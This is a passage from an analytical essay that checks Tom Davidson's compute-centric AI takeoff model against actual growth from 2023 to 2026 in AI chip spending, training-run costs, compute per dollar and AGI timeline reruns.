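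Davidson started from his estimate that the share grew tenfold every 18 months from 2012 to 2018. He assumed slower growth in future because it is hard to make ever more chips work together efficiently on one run. He called the result a "wild guess", and could imagine the share growing a hundredfold in one year or tenfold in four years.

### Why did Davidson expect spending to grow so slowly?

Davidson thought that after wake-up, compute would be limited by production rather than willingness to pay. So he asked how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as possible, and looked for comparable cases. The table converts his continuous rates to yearly growth factors. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

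| Comparison | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 1.06–1.20× |
| TSMC's revenue | 1.15–1.34× |
| Munitions production in wartime | 1.22–1.57× |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 1.15–1.42× |

Davidson gave the semiconductor industry's revenue the least weight, because weak demand had held it back. He roughly averaged the other three to get a continuous growth rate of 22%, or 1.25-fold a year. He wrote that a continuous rate above 40%, or 1.5-fold a year, would surprise him, since making chips is extremely complex and requires specialized workers.

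The actual rate from 2023 to 2025 was 81% in the same terms, twice the rate that would have surprised him. Davidson estimated the AI chip market at about $20 billion when he wrote. If it had grown 1.25-fold a year, it would have reached about $39 billion by 2025, a fifth of the $196 billion that buyers spent that year. He also cited extrapolations in which the market grows 15-fold by 2030, to $300 billion. By autumn 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $400 billion. Even without the networking equipment in that figure, the market has probably reached the 2030 level four years early.

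Davidson knew that the AI chip market was already growing at a continuous rate of about 30%, faster than his estimate. He gave this little weight because he thought AI chips were displacing other chips, which can't continue once AI chips make up most of the industry's output. Displacement probably accounts for a large part of the growth since then, and it has gone further than he expected. It may also go much further, because the components of four large designers' AI chips cost about $53 billion in 2025, while the whole semiconductor industry had revenue of $550 billion when Davidson wrote. His limit could still apply later, when AI chips use most of the world's advanced chip factories.

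### Does the definition of spending explain the miss?

Davidson's model implies that compute added grows about 1.6-fold a year after wake-up, with spending and compute per dollar each contributing half. Actual compute added grew 3.45-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and spending contributed about two thirds. Faster growth in spending accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two growth rates.

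However, Davidson wrote that he was thinking of "$ on FLOP globally" as the number of chips, and of compute per dollar as compute per chip. He ignored the possibility that high demand would raise the price of a given chip.

By that definition, the even split held up. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, the number of chips Nvidia sold and the speed of the average chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 per year. Measured in logarithms, both grew about twice as fast as Davidson assumed. The growth in the number of chips was just above the rate that would have surprised him.

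But the even split depends on counting a Blackwell as one chip, even though it contains two large pieces of silicon and an H100 contains one. Davidson was concerned with how much factories can produce, so counting pieces of silicon may be closer to what he meant. That count grew about 2.2-fold a year, as fast as spending on all AI chips, while the speed of each piece grew only 1.2-fold a year.

The model's starting point also covers more than AI chips. It uses an estimate by Drew Lohn, a researcher at the think tank CSET, that the world's discrete GPUs (separate graphics processors, including those in gaming computers) could do about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year. By the end of 2025, AI chips alone could do about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP a year, 30 times as much. At the model's post-wake-up rates, the total would have risen only about fivefold in that time. Davidson thought Lohn's estimate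 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so this comparison can't measure the growth rate precisely. But it suggests that a shift from gaming chips to AI chips can't explain the whole miss, unless the starting estimate was far too low.

### The share used in the largest run

The largest training run's share of the world's AI computation has grown, mostly because training runs have gotten longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power used to train frontier models grew about 2.4-fold a year and the total computing power of Nvidia's chips about 2.3-fold, so developers of the largest models were using a nearly constant fraction of the world's chips at any moment. But training runs also got about 1.5 times longer each year, so the largest run's share of a year's computation grew about 1.6-fold a year.

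This is close to Davidson's pre-wake-up rate and well below his post-wake-up rate. The table compares his assumptions about spending with the record.

| | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending | 1.2× | 1.25× | 2.2× (2023 to 2025) |
| Share used in the largest run | 1.7× | 3× | about 1.6× |
| Spending on the largest run | 2.1× | 3.7× | 3.5× (since 2020) |

Davidson's post-wake-up growth rate for spending on the largest run is nearly right, but he expected the growth to come from one developer taking a larger share of a slowly growing supply. Instead, the supply grew quickly and the developer's share grew more slowly. The trends in the last column cover different years, so the match may be less exact than it looks.

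The growth rate Davidson assumed for spending before wake-up was too low. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would have risen from $10 million in 2022 to about $110 million by July 2025, but Grok 4, released that month, cost $500 million. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest run will reach his 2030 figure of $4 billion in 2027.

Grok 4 used about 0.13% of the computation that the world's AI chips could have done in a year at full speed, so that share could still rise about 75-fold before reaching Davidson's cap. This would take about four years if the share tripled each year, or about nine if it grew 1.6-fold a year. In Davidson's model, growth in the largest training run drops from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold a year once the share reaches the cap. If the world's supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest run can also grow 2.5-fold a year even after reaching the cap.

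Lengthening training runs can't keep raising the share for long, though. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. GPT-4.5's training run took an estimated 90–165 days, so extending a run like that to a year would multiply its compute by two to four. To raise the share further, developers would have to use a larger fraction of the world's chips at once, which they hadn't been doing on the trend Epoch measured.

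### How research spending turns into cheaper compute

Cotra extrapolated a fixed trend in compute per dollar. Davidson instead made it depend on research spending, using what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. The core of it is a simple rule: each time cumulative research spending doubles, compute per dollar doubles r times. Cumulative spending is everything the industry has ever spent on research, adjusted for inflation. Written as an equation,

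growth in compute per dollar = r × growth in cumulative research spending

where both growth rates are continuous. Davidson estimated r by dividing one historical growth rate by the other.

| Period | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth in cumulative research spending | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

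Davidson set r to 5.2, so doubling cumulative research spending makes compute about 37 times cheaper, but each successive doubling takes twice as much money as the one before. In the simulations, r also falls as chips approach physical limits.

In Davidson's framework, annual research spending grows 4–5% a year before wake-up, and compute per dollar doubles about every three years. After wake-up, annual research spending grows at a continuous rate of 17% a year. If cumulative spending grew that fast, compute per dollar would grow at a continuous rate of 88% a year, doubling every nine months.

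But it takes many years to get there, because faster growth in annual spending barely changes the cumulative total at first. If annual spending has always grown 5% a year, that total is about 20 times the latest year's spending. Davidson calculated that cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%. He thought this might be too slow, since companies could more than double their research budgets in a single jump, but he doubted that the field could use so much money well.

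The incentive to spend more on research is already large. In the model, doubling compute per dollar requires raising cumulative research spending by about 14%. If the industry spent $80 billion in 2022, as Davidson assumed, the cumulative total was about $1.5 trillion, so doubling compute per dollar would cost a little over $200 billion. Buyers could then get the compute they bought in 2025 for about $98 billion less. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost of the research in a little over two years, though the companies that paid for it might not receive all of them.

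### Can the research model be tested?

Davidson's data on research spending end around 2022, so a direct test would need later figures covering the same companies and activities. One can still calculate how much research it would take for the model to explain the record.

Compute per dollar rose 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025. With r at 5.2, Davidson's model can explain the whole improvement only if cumulative research spending rose 18% in those two years. That would have required spending about $135 billion a year, roughly 70% above the 2022 level, but Davidson expected annual spending to grow only about 5% a year before wake-up.

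But research probably didn't produce all of the gain. About half of the gain from the H100 to the B200 came from Nvidia charging a smaller markup, which the model leaves out because it covers only better hardware. If markups also account for half of the total gain, the rest would require about $67 billion of research a year, less than the industry was already spending. The record is therefore consistent with anything from no increase in research spending to a large one.

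Recent research is also unlikely to have had a large effect yet, because there is a delay between designing a chip and producing it, which Davidson's simulations include. Nvidia and others began designing most of the chips sold in 2025 before the boom's revenue arrived, so a rise in research budgets since 2023 would mostly affect later chips.

The result also depends on what counts as relevant research. The $80 billion covers the whole semiconductor industry, most of which isn't working on AI chips. Davidson noted that a narrower measure might be better over short periods, when companies mainly adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI. Nvidia's research spending grew at a continuous rate of 14% from 2005 to 2021, while compute per dollar for GPUs grew at 28%, so using only Nvidia's budget would give an r of about 2. Nvidia's cumulative research spending would then have had to grow about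 24% a year to explain the full gain from 2023 to 2025. That's plausible, because its annual spending grew about 21% a year from 2016 to 2021.

One of the model's predictions looks wrong so far. Davidson expected progress in compute per dollar to keep slowing during the 2020s until wake-up, because growth in cumulative research spending was slowing. Instead, the amount of compute the average dollar bought grew faster than the long-run trend. He had warned that a measure restricted to AI chips might give the opposite forecast.

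### Had wake-up happened?

In the simulations, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by how much people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that companies would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Davidson's rule of thumb is that automating 1% of tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, so automating 6% would add about $3 trillion.

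Spending took off well before that. In June 2023, Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, and Nvidia's compute revenue more than tripled that fiscal year. It is harder to tell whether AI has since passed 6%. The threshold concerns what AI could do, which can't be determined from AI companies' revenue, and Davidson acknowledged that most of his measures of capability aren't straightforward to observe. AI has improved enormously since 2023 and may well have crossed the threshold by late 2026.

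Davidson's estimate for world spending was too low whether wake-up came in 2023 or later, because his growth rates before and after it are almost the same. If it came in 2023, production expanded much faster than he thought possible. If it came later, production did so even before he expected investors to try their hardest.

The date of wake-up matters more for the largest run. If wake-up hadn't happened by 2025, the years since 2022 don't test the post-wake-up rates, and the near match with spending on the largest run is a coincidence. Growth could then speed up further when wake-up comes, but companies have already used some of the room to increase spending by raising it early. Davidson noted that the more developers scale up before AI becomes very capable, the less they can scale up suddenly afterward.

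A single trigger probably doesn't describe investors' behavior well. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending, so training budgets were growing fast long before AI could automate much. Davidson thought that either revenue or impressive demonstrations could attract the money, and ChatGPT was such a demonstration. He listed as a weakness that his framework didn't model companies' incentives to invest, and he called his before-and-after assumptions "hacky".

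Current spending looks more like what Davidson expected after wake-up, when investment would grow as fast as possible until it reached trillions of dollars a year. Hyperscaler capex will be close to $800 billion in 2026, and analysts expect it to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

### Crox's report card

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and reran the model. The blogger Scott Alexander uses Crox's results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to judge Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. He concludes that both were close on spending and compute per dollar but far off on algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200% a year.

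According to Alexander's figures, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. That growth is the product of a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute and a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency. Measured in logarithms, underestimated algorithmic progress accounts for about 77% of the gap between forecast and actual growth. That share falls to about 59% using the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch AI now reports.

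Crox gave a lower figure for the growth Davidson expected, 2.5-fold a year. It seems to be lower because Crox read Davidson's continuous rates as ordinary yearly percentages and assumed very slow hardware progress. Adding up the pre-wake-up rates in the full report gives about 3.4-fold a year, much closer to Alexander's number.

Alexander's favorable verdict on Davidson's spending forecast is about right for training runs but wrong for the world's chips. Davidson expected the cost of the largest run to grow 2.1-fold a year before wake-up. That is close to the actual rate of about 2.5-fold that Crox used, but further from the newer estimate of 3.5-fold. Davidson did not predict the data center buildout, though Alexander says the two forecasters more or less did. World spending on chips grew 2.2-fold a year, and Davidson thought even 1.5-fold would be surprising.

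Davidson's framework allows for the growing length of training runs, although Alexander writes that both forecasters ignored it. Davidson measures the largest run as a share of all the computation the world's chips could do in a year, so a run that uses the same chips for twice as long takes up twice the share.

The large error on world spending had little effect on Davidson's dates. When Crox raised the post-wake-up growth of chip spending, as a share of world output, from 19% to 40% a year, takeoff came only about four months earlier. The model's dates depend much more on how quickly algorithms improve and how much compute is needed for AGI, meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

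### Where the 2030 date came from

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. But besides changing the growth rates, Crox cut the effective compute needed for AGI from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, a factor of 5,000. The table shows when AI can automate all tasks under each change.

| Settings | Year |
|---|---|
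| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's own forecast ranged from 2026 in an aggressive scenario to 2035 in a conservative one, with a mean of 2030. Epoch's data alone moved the date about five years earlier, but it was still well after 2030.

The lower requirement depends on a judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's framework then uses the compute behind those systems to infer how much more is needed to automate everything. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and acknowledged that the number was hard to support with data.

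The growth rates in the rerun may also have been too high. To represent training budgets that grow 2.5-fold a year, Crox set the growth rate of the largest run's share to 1.5, meaning 150%. If the simulation uses continuous rates, as Davidson's report does, that setting produces 4.5-fold growth a year. The simulation appears to use them, because its original setting of 0.5475 is almost exactly the continuous rate that produces Davidson's 80-fold increase over eight years. If so, the dates that use the new growth rates are too early.

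Crox left the growth of world chip spending at Davidson's original value and attributed all the extra growth in training budgets to a rising share of that spending going to a training run. He reasoned that the AI boom had not yet meaningfully expanded total chip production. This approach reproduces the cost of recent runs, but it makes the share reach its 10% cap too soon. In a more accurate rerun, world spending on AI chips would grow faster and the share more slowly, so training runs could keep growing quickly for longer.
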